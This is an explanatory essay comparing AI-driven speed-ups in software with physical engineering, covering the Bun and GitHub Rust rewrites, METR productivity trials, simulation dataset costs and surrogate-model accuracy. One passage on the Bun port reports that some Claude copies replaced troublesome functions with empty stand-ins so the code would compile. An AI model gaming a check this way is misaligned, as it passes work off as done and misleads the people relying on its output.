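# Can AI speed up physical engineering as much as software?

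## What would it mean for AI to speed up engineering as much as software?

Engineers make things that meet a need at an acceptable cost, whether those are the physical objects made by mechanical, electrical and aerospace engineers or the programs made by software engineers. During 2025 and 2026, AI systems took over a large share of writing and testing software, and some jobs that would once have taken a team a year now take weeks or even days. Whether work on aircraft, batteries and factory goods could speed up as much depends on where the time goes in each kind of work. It also depends on what people measure when they estimate AI's effect on software speed, since their results range from a slight slowdown to a gain of more than thirtyfold.

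### The engineering loop

The people who develop a valve to shut off the water in a pipe go through a cycle of steps, called the engineering loop, usually more than once.

1. Somebody writes down the requirement. The valve must pass 200 litres a minute when open, say, hold back a certain pressure when shut, and still seal after 100,000 openings.
2. A designer draws a shape and picks the materials.
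3. An analyst simulates the shape on a computer to see how the water will flow and where the metal will strain.
4. A workshop makes a prototype, which may mean waiting for a casting or for new tools.
5. Technicians put the prototype on a rig and measure flow, leaks and wear.
6. The team changes the shape and tries again, or goes back to whoever wrote the requirement and asks for an easier one.
7. A factory sets up production and has to show that the ten-thousandth valve works as well as the prototype did.

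Where safety is at stake a regulator must also approve the product, which the trade calls certification.

A simulation calculates how an object behaves, and the conventional program that runs it is called a solver. The solver starts from physical equations that nobody can solve exactly for a shape as complicated as the inside of a valve. So it divides the space into a mesh of small cells and calculates approximate values for each cell repeatedly until they settle. For flows of air or liquid, engineers call this computational fluid dynamics, or CFD. Anand (2025), in *AI and the Promise of Hardware Iteration at Software Speed*, describes meshes with millions or even billions of points and single runs that take hours, sometimes days. Anand also says that one full cycle of design, simulation, prototyping and testing takes weeks to months. Anand writes for a16z, an investment firm that is trying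 to attract start-ups in this field and so has some interest in making the old way look slow. A plain water valve would presumably be at the quick end of the range.

There are two main ways to use AI in the loop. A surrogate model is a neural network trained on a solver's past results to predict the answer for a new shape in seconds. An engineering agent is an AI system that repeatedly changes a design drawing, runs a solver or a surrogate, and uses the result to decide the next change. Somebody first has to produce the training examples, which cost far more than the text and code that language models learn from.

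Neither tool shortens the wear test. If the rig opens and shuts the valve once every ten seconds, it needs eleven and a half days to reach 100,000 openings. Ten rigs could test ten valves in that time, but each test would still take just as long.

A programmer goes through the same steps but waits far less. To build, the programmer runs a compiler, which turns written code into a working program. To test, the programmer runs a test suite, a set of checks that each run part of the program and compare the result with the right answer. For a small change, both steps take seconds. The checks run on the product itself, whereas a simulation of a valve runs on a description of the valve. Copying the finished program costs almost nothing, so there is no factory to set up.

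Two different quantities go by the name of speed-up here. Task speed-up is how much faster one step becomes. End-to-end speed-up is how much sooner the finished product arrives. Suppose a surrogate model cuts the valve's flow simulation from ten hours to ten seconds. That is a task speed-up of 3,600. If the whole valve took six months, and the team ran ten such simulations one after another in that time, the valve arrives about four days earlier. The saving grows if cheap simulation lets the team skip a prototype, which is the real hope. Even a company that sells surrogate models concedes the point: PhysicsX's *The Real Promise of Physics AI Isn't Faster Simulation* (2026) describes one step getting dramatically faster while the process around it keeps its old structure. (PhysicsX's remedy is to sell software for the rest of the process too.)

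### How fast software work has become

One of the fastest documented cases is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that porting the program's 535,496 lines took 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at a time. The bill was around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, who had early access to the model, so this is an insider's account, though an unusually detailed one.

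For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked only for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. None of the first draft worked. At one stage the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. The code then went through a test suite of more than a million individual checks. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Between 8 and 14 May the project's servers ran tests on 135 builds, though some of those runs stopped early. Testing that many builds in a week probably explains the project's speed better than how fast Claude wrote the code, since a hardware team on Anand's timetable would still have been waiting for the result of its first iteration.

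GitHub's rebuild of the software that runs its Copilot coding agent took longer, and the product kept releasing new versions throughout. The project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, for around $120,000 in AI usage and roughly three weeks of the lead engineer's own time, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). That engineer, Stephen Toub, estimated that a whole team would have needed a year or two. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), he writes that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before coding agents. The new code was added in 128 separate packages of changes, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software, according to Jovanović's *GitHub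 Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), although GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents.

In calendar time, Bun's port was about 33 times faster than Sumner's estimate for doing it by hand, and GitHub's was 3.5 to 7 times faster than Toub's estimate. The labour savings were larger in both cases. But both comparisons depend on a guess by the person who did the job about how long it would have taken by hand.

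Controlled trials avoid that guess, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has run the best-known ones. In its first trial, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) notes in a review of the evidence. People still quote this result, but it describes the tools of early 2025.

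METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the trial partly failed because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 newcomers (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR regards its figures as a likely lower bound on the speedup.

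The newest trial is narrower, measuring the gain from one AI model to a later one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, gave every participant eight hours of active working time to make a script for training an AI model run faster, and randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 reached in about 4.4 hours the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it doesn't show the gain over unaided work, which is presumably larger. No recent trial has measured that gain precisely, partly because it has become so hard to find developers willing to work without AI.

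### Why a rewrite is a favourable case

Trials that find speedups of a few per cent are consistent with rewrites that appear to be done many times faster, because a rewrite is close to the ideal job for a coding agent. The old program already defines what the new one has to do, and the agent can read or run it whenever the behaviour of some part is in doubt. Bun's test suite also helped because it was written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same million checks applied to both the Zig and Rust versions.

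Speed also removes a problem that used to ruin such projects. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months used to take 18 or more, because colleagues kept adding features to the old program and the new one had to catch up. An 11-day rewrite largely avoids this, since the old program hardly changes in that time.

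Even so, the checks did not catch everything. Early on, when the goal was just to get the code to compile, some copies of Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, and Sumner had to change the instructions. After the port, users and developers found 19 new faults, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, necessary code sat inside a safety check that Rust leaves out of finished builds, so a feature worked in development but failed in the release. Engineer's Codex says more generally that agents tend to miss undocumented behaviour in old systems.

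New products are harder because there is often no right answer to check against. Teams work out whether a feature is needed, or how a screen should feel to use, by trial and error with real people. New software can still come quickly. OpenAI describes three engineers who started with an empty project and, by directing its Codex agent, had around a million lines of code after five months. Sumner's port added about as much code in roughly a fourteenth of the time. The comparison is loose because the OpenAI team started with an older model, but one would expect a new product to take longer than a port.

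The closest physical equivalent of the Bun port would be remaking an existing valve in a new metal, with a rig that could build and test twenty versions a day, but such jobs are rare.

### From faster coding to finished software

Dubach estimates that writing code is 25 to 35% of the work over a program's life. If AI made the writing instant, 65 to 75% of the work would remain. People would still have to decide what to build, review it, release it and repair it.

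*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 through their code, task lists and calendars. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, the paper could compare those that had adopted them with those that had not yet done so. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of changes submitted for review by 23%. The rise in completed tasks and projects was too small to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The extra code was held up at review, where a colleague reads each change before it is accepted. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes were sent back for revision.

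A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, summarised in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found larger effects that fade in the same way. Developers who used AI raised their coding activity by up to 180%, but they started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases than developers who did not. The two studies probably differ partly because Chen and Stratton average over everyone in a firm that has bought the tools, including people who barely use them. Their data also end before the strongest models of 2026 came out, so a repeat today might well find larger effects.

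In the big rewrites, people got past the review problem by reviewing less of the code by hand. Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines at GitHub. Sumner read a good deal of Bun's code himself but relied on tests and AI reviewers for much of it. This works when the tests are thorough enough to trust, but it would be a risky way to approve a new product.

At Anthropic, one of the heaviest users of coding agents, staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, warns that this does not mean eight times as much research, and calculates that coding agents alone had made researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. A METR team later spent 11 weeks examining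 the company and reached a similar figure using a different method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Still, the company records are consistent with an eightfold rise in code and a rough doubling in progress.

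Some of the benefit does not show up as time saved. METR (2026) surveyed developers separately about speed, meaning how long a task takes, and value, meaning what they or their team would find worth having. Bun shows why the two can differ. Sumner says that without AI, the team would never have spent a year on the port and would have gone on fixing crashes one by one. The port made a better product possible, but it did not save the team a year of work they had planned to do.

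How much time AI saved on Bun also depends on which stage counts as finished. After 11 days, the new code passed every test and went into the main version of the project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, began shipping with it on 17 June, 45 days after the start. On 8 July, after 66 days, eleven rounds of security review and extensive repairs, the official release was still only available as a preview. If the version written by hand needed the same extra time for checking, the speedup would fall from 33 times to about six at best.

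To compare software with physical products, it is useful to measure the time from requirement to a working, approved product. For the valve, that runs from when somebody writes down 200 litres a minute to when a valve off the production line has passed its tests and whoever has to approve it has signed. Few software studies measure exactly this time. Releases per developer, for instance, is a measure of output, not of how long each release takes. The evidence roughly suggests that AI has shortened this time for ordinary software work by somewhere between no measurable amount and a factor of two, and for the best-suited rewrites by a factor of perhaps four to seven. Physical engineering would need a much smaller speedup to match those figures than to match eleven days against a year.

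## Why does engineering data cost more than text?

The models that sped up software learned mostly from text and code that people had already written for other reasons, and the companies that trained the models seldom paid for that writing. Much less free data exists for engineering. A company that wants a model to predict how a new wing or valve will behave usually has to make its own training examples, buy them, or persuade another company to share.

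A training example can be a page of text, one simulated car, one wear test result, or the sensor readings recorded as one valve comes off a production line. These examples differ greatly in cost, how long they take to obtain, and how much a model can learn from them.

### What one example costs

Simulations are the easiest to price, because several groups have published large sets of them for training surrogate models and reported how much computing they used. *DrivAerML* (Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 500 versions of one car. Each simulation divided the surrounding air into about 160 million cells, and a typical one used 1,536 processor cores for around 40 hours, or 61,440 core-hours. The team rented 96-core machines from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Cloud Mercato's price list, *hpc6a.48xlarge by Amazon Web Services*, gives $2.88 an hour for one of these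 machines in Ohio, or three cents per core-hour. At that rate, a typical simulation costs $1,843 and all 500 cost about $920,000, excluding storage and staff.

DrivAerNet++ is a larger and cheaper set, with 8,000 cars and 24 million cells for each of the newer ones. Elrefaie, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *DrivAerNet++*, put the computing at roughly 3 million core-hours. Half of the cars came from an earlier set, which *DrivAerNet* (2024) puts at 352,000 core-hours. Each new car therefore took somewhere between 660 and 750 core-hours, depending on whether the 3 million includes the older work. At three cents, that is $20 to $23. (The simulations ran on a university cluster with different processors, so the conversion is rough.)

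The most detailed public dataset is of an airliner with its flaps and slats, the movable surfaces at the back and front of the wing, extended for take-off or landing. For *HiLiftAeroML*, Ashton, Clark and colleagues (2026) simulated 180 arrangements of these surfaces at ten angles to the oncoming air, which gave 1,800 cases of 300 to 500 million cells each. The median case took 351 hours of GPU time, or about 11 hours on 32 GPUs. GPU rental prices vary a lot, but each dollar on the hourly rate adds $351 to the median case and about $836,000 to the whole campaign. Making the data took 16 times as much GPU time as the main training runs that used it, whereas training is usually the largest computing expense for language models.

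If downloading and cleaning a page of text takes one second on one core, which is probably an overestimate, the page costs less than a thousandth of a cent at the same three cents per core-hour. The money for one DrivAerML car would then pay for about 220 million pages. This leaves out the writer's time and the fees some owners charge for their text. But even if a developer commissioned new pages at $20 each, one car would cost as much as 92 of them.

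A physical experiment has no standard price. Suppose testing the valve that has to open and shut 100,000 times costs $200 a day for the rig and a share of a technician's time. The test takes eleven and a half days, so one result costs about $2,300, plus the cost of making the valve. Readings from an existing production line cost almost nothing extra, because the sensors are already there to control the process.

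| One example | Price | Wait | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Under a thousandth of a cent | About a second | A few hundred words on any subject |
| Car in DrivAerNet++ | $20–23 | Just under 3 hours | Averaged flow in 24 million cells |
| Car in DrivAerML | $1,843 | 40 hours | Averaged flow in 160 million cells, from a run that followed the larger eddies |
| Aircraft in HiLiftAeroML | 351 GPU-hours | 11 hours | Averaged flow in 300–500 million cells, from a run that followed the larger eddies |
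| Valve wear test | About $2,300 (assuming $200 a day) | 11.5 days | A few leak and wear readings from a real valve |
| Valve on a production line | Almost nothing extra | Seconds or minutes | A few sensor readings, nearly always from a good valve |

### How much a model can learn from it

A simulation takes up far more bytes than a page of text. HiLiftAeroML fills 66.9 terabytes, or about 37 gigabytes per case, as much as 12 million pages at three kilobytes each. But most of those numbers describe air that behaves nearly the same as the air in the next cell. The cases also resemble one another. Sixteen settings determine the shape of every car in DrivAerML, so a model trained on all 500 is trained only on variations of one car.

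*AeroZoo* (Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) measured this lack of variety with a score that equals one if every shape in a collection is identical, and equals the number of shapes if all of them are completely different. A sample of 400 assorted machine parts scored about 388, which was 36 times the score for 400 versions of a single car design. The 400 cars therefore offer about as much variety as eleven unrelated objects, whereas 400 web pages could easily cover 400 subjects. The ratio between the two scores ranges from 23 to 64, depending on how strict the measure of similarity is.

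A wind tunnel produces less data than a simulation, typically the forces on the car and the pressure at selected points, but the data comes from real air and a real car. It can also be quicker, because once the car is in the tunnel, engineers can change the wind speed, the angle or the ride height and measure again, whereas every change needs a new simulation. Ashton and colleagues explain that car companies therefore typically simulate only some of the conditions they measure in the tunnel. Physical data costs the most when each result requires a new object.

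Unlike experiments, production lines generate plenty of examples, but most of them contain little new information. If a factory makes 1,000 valves a day and one is faulty, a year of records covers 365,000 valves, only 365 of them faulty. A model would learn a lot from data recorded while the line ran at bad settings, but few managers would spoil a day's output to collect it.

### Many cheap cases or a few expensive ones

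The two car sets differ in price by a factor of more than eighty, and mesh size explains only a factor of about seven. Most of the rest comes from simulating how the flow changes over time. Air moving past a car breaks up into eddies of many sizes. The cheaper kind of simulation, called RANS, calculates one averaged flow and uses an approximate formula for the eddies' overall effect. The more expensive kind follows the larger eddies as they form and drift away, in steps of a fraction of a millisecond, until the average settles. For DrivAerML, the software continued each run until it had estimated the car's drag coefficient to within 0.0015.

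Engineers call this closeness to the real physics fidelity. The budget for simulating DrivAerML's 500 cars would have covered more than 40,000 cars at the fidelity of DrivAerNet++. Elrefaie and colleagues argue that lower-fidelity data is good enough for the early stages of design, where a model needs to see many different shapes, and that thousands of high-fidelity cases would take too much computing and storage. The objection is that RANS is unreliable where the air separates from the surface, as it does behind most cars, and adding more RANS examples doesn't fix this because a model trained on them learns the same errors.

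How much this matters depends on whether the error is the same for every car. If the cheap method overstates every car's drag by 5%, engineers can still use it to pick the best of ten designs. If it overstates some by 2% and others by 10%, they may pick the wrong one.

*Fluid Intelligence* (Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra, 2025) concludes that the best route to a general model of fluid flow is expensive, high-fidelity data that records how the flow changes over time. As a compromise, Elrefaie and colleagues suggest training on many cheap cases and then on a few expensive ones. That seems sensible on a limited budget, but the second stage still needs the right kind of expensive cases, which tend to be the most expensive of all. In HiLiftAeroML, the median case took 150 GPU-hours at the shallowest angle and 559 at the steepest, where the air had broken away from much of the wing and the average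 took longer to settle. Surrogate models also make their largest errors in such cases.

### Feedback in seconds or in months

AI companies now train coding models with reinforcement learning as well as on existing code. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well when scoring is cheap and automatic, as it is with a test suite. If a suite runs for ten seconds on one core that costs three cents an hour, a million runs cost $83 and take less than three hours on a thousand cores.

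A million simulations would cost at least $20 million at the DrivAerNet++ price and $1.8 billion at the DrivAerML price. A million valve tests on ten rigs would take more than 3,000 years.

Physical test results are also noisy. Suppose that leakage after 100,000 openings typically varies by 10% between valves of the same design, and that a new seal cuts the average by 5%. If the team tests only one valve of each design, the variation between valves could easily hide the improvement. By the usual statistical rule, the team needs about 32 valves of each design before an improvement of that size stands out clearly. With ten rigs, those 64 tests take seven rounds, or 81 days. Most software tests produce the same result every time, so one run is enough.

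Surrogate models could restore some of the quick feedback. In *CarBench*, Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues (2025) timed eleven model configurations on cars from DrivAerNet++, and the most accurate ones predicted the pressure over a car's surface in about 30 milliseconds. At that speed, a single GPU could score a million designs in a little over eight hours. But when an AI system optimises a design against a surrogate, the accuracy of the surrogate's predictions limits the quality of the design.

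### Why more rigs don't shorten the wait

Latency is how long one experiment takes from start to result. Throughput is how many experiments finish in a given period. If every rig stays busy, throughput is the number of rigs divided by the latency.

One valve rig finishes 31 tests a year, and a hundred finish about 3,150. But a team that needs to see one result before it chooses the next design gets 31 rounds of improvement a year, however many rigs it owns. With a hundred rigs, it can try a hundred designs in each round, so each choice is better informed. By comparison, the Bun project tested 135 builds in about a week.

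Simulations run in parallel too. Each car simulation in DrivAerNet++ used 256 of the cluster's 2,880 cores, so eleven could run at once. A new car took just under three hours. Simulating 4,000 of them would take well over a year one at a time, but about six weeks eleven at a time. Sharpe and colleagues produced AeroZoo, a set of 3,815 flow problems, even faster. They ran it between 13 September and 2 October 2026, finishing a case about every seven minutes on average. Yet the average case needed 2,100 core-hours, or 22 hours on a 96-core machine.

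Unlike a wear test, a simulation can also be made to finish sooner by splitting its mesh among more processors. The speedup is limited because the solver must finish each time step before starting the next. Ashton and colleagues point out that some methods need millions of steps on a fine mesh.

The two main uses of data are limited by different things. Collecting a training set depends mostly on throughput. The examples don't depend on each other, so a company with enough money can collect many at once. When a team is improving a particular product, latency is usually the main limit, because each version builds on what the team learned from the last one.

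### Private and scattered records

Engineering firms have built up a great deal of data from decades of simulating and testing products, but outsiders can see very little of it. Partly for this reason, Prometheus, a start-up that wants to build what it calls an artificial general engineer, was raising $12 billion in June 2026. In the CNBC interview *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026), Bezos says that language models learned from material already on the internet, while Prometheus has to create data sets, which he calls "a very expensive investment", and get into others that are "very hard to access". He has a reason to stress the difficulty, because he also presents the data as an advantage over competitors, but the size of the fund-raising suggests that he is sincere. Prometheus may also buy parts of companies, with the stated purpose of improving how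 they make things, and would presumably get their records too.

The public datasets get around secrecy by leaving out real products. DrivAerML and DrivAerNet++ use the DrivAer, a research model that combines features of the BMW 3 Series and the Audi A4. Boeing engineers helped write the HiLiftAeroML paper, but the aircraft in it is a public NASA reference design. An earlier group simulated 1,000 versions of the DrivAer and showed that a surrogate could speed up car design, but even that data never became public. According to Elrefaie and colleagues, most studies in the field use small private datasets or their own ways of preparing the data, so nobody can properly compare the results.

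Much of the data would be hard to interpret without its background, even if the archives were opened. In the *Daedalus* essay *Physics Is Different*, Smidt (2026) describes datasets scattered across laboratories and file formats, with the information needed to interpret them often surviving only in lab notebooks or private scripts. To share a measurement properly, a scientist has to document how the instrument was behaving, how noisy it was and how uncertain the result is, which takes a lot of work and brings little reward.

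A drag figure is hard to reuse without a description of the test conditions. In AeroZoo, the same car at the same speed has 13% more drag between the solid walls of a confined box than in open air, and a second stream of air from the side raises the force along the car about twentyfold. Someone who finds an old file with a shape and a drag figure, but no description of the tunnel, cannot tell which conditions produced the figure. Source code is easier to reuse because a programmer can often run it and see what it does.

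Fields also differ in how they collect data. Particle physicists at the Large Hadron Collider record enormous numbers of collisions under nearly identical conditions, and they have spent decades building shared systems to check and sort them. Materials researchers use dozens of instruments, each showing a different aspect of the sample, and may get only a few hours on the one they need. Smidt concludes that there is no single point where AI can be introduced into physics, and that the applications that work today all rely on deep local expertise. Smidt is writing about research rather than product design, but a company that makes both pumps and circuit boards probably faces a similar problem.

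Failures are probably the worst-recorded results. A team that drops a seal design after three bad tests has little reason to write them up, and a competitor may well repeat all three. Public code is better documented because the tools programmers use to store it keep the mistakes along with the corrections. AeroZoo sets a good example for simulation by listing the 208 cases that failed its checks and the 337 that ran out of time, out of 4,360 planned.

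### Can simulators generate unlimited data?

This scarcity may not last. Engineers can simulate as many new cases as they can pay to compute, without permission from a car company. Software can generate thousands of new shapes, and it produced most of those in AeroZoo. At DrivAerML's price per case, a million cases would use about 15% of the $12 billion that Prometheus was raising. GPU solvers have also typically cut run times by a factor of ten. Bezos says that simulating all the physics, down to the manufacturing processes, is very difficult but possible.

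This is a strong reply for airflow around simple, clean shapes, but it gets weaker as the shapes become more like real products. A solver needs a surface with no gaps or overlaps, and engineering drawings often have both. Ashton and colleagues say that cleaning up a complicated drawing by hand can take weeks. Software can instead wrap a new surface around the object, but this loses some accuracy. The public car sets largely avoid the problem because their makers cleaned a few base models and then stretched them automatically, which is also why the cars are so alike. More varied sets would require more cleaning. AI agents may well take over much of that work, since it happens entirely on a computer, and this limit could then ease quickly.

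More accurate simulations take far more computation. A simulation that followed every eddy would need no approximate formula for turbulence, but the computation required grows with the cube of the Reynolds number, which rises with the speed and size of the object. Doubling the speed multiplies the work by eight. *Fluid Intelligence* judges such simulations out of reach for complicated shapes at realistic speeds, even on the largest supercomputers. HiLiftAeroML also compromises by using flow conditions that match a scale model in a wind tunnel rather than a full-size airliner in flight. Hard cases are also more likely to be missing from datasets. Of the 337 AeroZoo cases that ran out of time, 230 were in the highest of its five ranges of Reynolds number.

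Simulations also don't all use the same equations. An engineer chooses a turbulence formula, and may add chemistry or heat, depending on the job. Different choices give different answers for the same shape, so training a model on a mixture requires labeling each example with the choices behind it.

The unlimited data from a simulation also covers only the effects that somebody has written into the solver. The flow of water through the valve is a good candidate for simulation, but the slow wear of the seal is a poor one, because simulating it requires knowing how fast that particular rubber wears against that particular metal, which people learn by running wear tests.

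## How do models trained on simulations work, and do they handle new designs?

A surrogate model estimates what the solver would have calculated. Its accuracy depends mostly on how many simulations it was trained on and how closely the new shape and the flow around it resemble those in the simulations.

### From a car body to a drag figure

For a car, the input starts with a mesh of small flat triangles that represents its surface. Software records the positions of a large sample of the triangles and usually the directions they face. The engineer adds the flow conditions, such as the speed and angle of the oncoming air, and chooses the points where the network will make predictions. At each point, the network predicts the pressure and three other numbers. On the car's surface, these are the friction of the air in three directions, and in the surrounding air, they are the air's velocity in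 three directions. Adding up the pressure and friction over the whole surface gives the total force of the air on the car, and the part of that force that pushes the car backwards is the drag.

Many of the most accurate networks are transformers, the design behind language models. In a transformer, every point can influence the prediction at every other point, which suits airflow because the shape of the bonnet affects the pressure on the rear window. But a million points make about 500 billion pairs, far too many to process individually. Transolver, a network that much recent research builds on, instead sorts the points into a limited number of overlapping groups. It combines the information from the points in each group, passes information between the groups, and then sends the results back to the individual points.

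Training begins with a network whose parameters, the millions of numbers inside it, are random. The training program picks a simulated car, runs the network on it and compares the predictions at thousands of points with the solver's results. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the average squared difference. Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates*, repeated this step 100,000 times for a network with 32 million parameters. The step doesn't check the predictions against the equations of fluid flow, so the network only learns to imitate the solver.

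Researchers then test the network on cars that they kept out of the training. The usual score is the relative error, which divides the size of the misses by the size of the true values:

relative error = √(sum of squared misses) ÷ √(sum of squared true values)

Good networks predict the surface pressure on new versions of a familiar car with a relative error of about 4%. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100%. The error in total drag can be much smaller, because overestimates at some points partly cancel underestimates at others.

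The errors tend to be largest close to the surface. Air touching the car sticks to it, while air a short distance away moves at nearly full speed, so the velocity changes very quickly across a thin layer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Anisotropic Boundary Correction for Aerodynamic Simulation*, point out that networks can predict the overall flow quite well but still do badly in this layer, which is where the lift and drag come from. Their add-on treats changes along the surface separately from changes at right angles to it. It cut the error near the surface by about 38% on average when added to several existing networks.

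### More simulations or a bigger network?

Language models improved for years partly because companies kept making them bigger. Sharpe and colleagues tested whether size helps car aerodynamics models in the same way. They used the 483 complete public simulations in DrivAerML, the compute-intensive set based on one car design. They trained Transolver on up to 400 of them and tested it on 48 others. Increasing the model from 20 million to 354 million parameters changed the error by less than 3%, no more than the difference between training runs with different random starting points. Using four times as much training compute lowered the error by about 4%, and each doubling of the number of cars lowered it by about 12%.

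They summarise the effect of data in a formula, where D is the number of training cars:

error = 0.0309 + b × (D/100)^−0.61

The first term is the minimum error, about 3.1%, however many cars are in the training set. The second term shrinks as the training set grows. Sharpe and colleagues don't state b, but their errors of 0.0393 to 0.0399 at 400 cars imply that it is about 0.02. The error comes within 10% of the minimum when the second term falls to 0.0031, which takes between 2,000 and 2,300 cars. At $1,843 per simulation, going from 400 cars to 2,100 would cost about $3.1 million and lower the error from 3.9% to 3.4%.

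This formula may be too pessimistic. The evidence for the floor comes mostly from training sets of 50 cars or fewer. From 100 cars upwards, a curve without a floor fits better, and it gives an error of about 2.9% at 2,100 cars, which is below the supposed floor. Some floor must exist, because each simulation covers only a few seconds of flow and its averages contain noise. Sharpe and colleagues estimate that this noise alone would produce an error of about 1.7%, so the real floor is probably between 1.7% and 3.1%. Even on the curve without a floor, halving today's error would take about 47 times as many cars, or roughly 19,000, at a cost of $35 million.

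Training on 400 examples doesn't teach Transolver well enough how the pressures change from one car to the next. The size of the network does not seem to be the limit, because when Sharpe and colleagues trained it on a single car, it reproduced that car's pressures to within 0.9%.

### A new shape or a new setting

Those tests all used new versions of the car in the training set. Engineers often want predictions for designs unlike those in the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution cases. Surrogates can be much less accurate on these designs. One of the networks that Zhou and colleagues trained on DrivAerML had an average error of 4.8% on other cars from the same set. On DrivAerNet++ its error was 42%. Both sets start from the same research car, but they differ in mesh, air speed and the treatment of turbulence, and DrivAerNet++ has more varied bodies. On delta-winged aircraft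 the error was 97%, barely better than predicting zero everywhere.

Some failures of this kind come from how the data was prepared, not from the physics. In most car datasets every car points the same way, and a network can come to depend on that. In *ISLA*, Sharpe (2026) rotated cars together with the air flowing around them, which makes no physical difference, and the surface-pressure error of two leading networks rose from 4% to more than 100%. Choosing the surface points by a different rule instead raised it to about 30%. Sharpe's own network, also called ISLA, never receives coordinates. It uses distances and angles between parts of the surface, which stay the same when the whole scene turns, and such changes alter its error by at most 1%. The practical harm is limited, because an engineer could turn the car back before running an older network.

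Sharpe and colleagues built AeroZoo to find out which kinds of unfamiliar problems networks handle poorly. Its 3,815 flow problems combine seven families of shapes, including cars, aircraft, machine parts and rounded blobs, with eight enclosures (boxes, spheres and ducts that the air flows through). The benchmark uses the 2,816 problems whose average flow had settled. For each test, the team retrained the network without one kind of problem, then tested it on that kind.

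| Kept out of training | Test problems | Error from assuming uniform flow | ISLA's error | Times worse than with full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random test) | 515 | 44% | 8.2% | – |
| Blobs | 872 | 41% | 8.5% | 1.0 |
| Machine parts | 224 | 47% | 11.7% | 1.0 |
| Reynolds numbers of a million or more | 1,001 | 38% | 12.5% | 1.8 |
| Every enclosure except boxes | 692 | 24% | 25.7% | 3.8 |
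| Boxes with two inlets | 459 | 166% | 145% | 8.4 |

The errors are in velocity, as a share of the incoming air's speed. The uniform-flow column gives the error from crudely guessing that the air keeps its incoming velocity everywhere. The last column compares ISLA with a copy trained on some problems of every type, using only problems that neither had trained on. The error for machine parts is 11.7%, but the last column shows no increase there because those problems are harder to begin with.

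ISLA's predictions were about as accurate for unseen families of shapes as for familiar ones, but much worse for unseen enclosures. Outside boxes, ISLA did slightly worse than the crude guess, and with two inlets it did only a little better. A rival network, GeoTransolver, failed on the same tests. The exact multiples are uncertain because ISLA had only two training runs per test, and results on the hardest tests varied a lot between runs. But that is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.0 and 3.8.

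ISLA probably did well on a seventh family of shapes because it had trained on six others, at many sizes and angles, so the new shapes were not very different from its training data. The car network that failed on aircraft had trained on only one car design.

Even on familiar kinds of problem, a general surrogate is still much less accurate than a solver. In the cases Sharpe and colleagues checked, refining the mesh changed the solver's velocities by about 1.4% of the incoming speed. ISLA's error of 8.2% is about six times as large.

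### Why the edges of the flow matter so much

The same equations describe the flow around every car and inside every pipe. The solution for a particular case is determined by its boundary conditions, which specify where the fluid enters and how fast, where it leaves, and which walls slow it down by friction. At speeds well below that of sound, a change anywhere on the boundary affects the flow everywhere, because the pressure adjusts throughout the space. For the simplest equations, as Sharpe explains, the flow at any point is a weighted sum of contributions from every part of the boundary. Real flows are not simple sums, but they still depend on the whole boundary.

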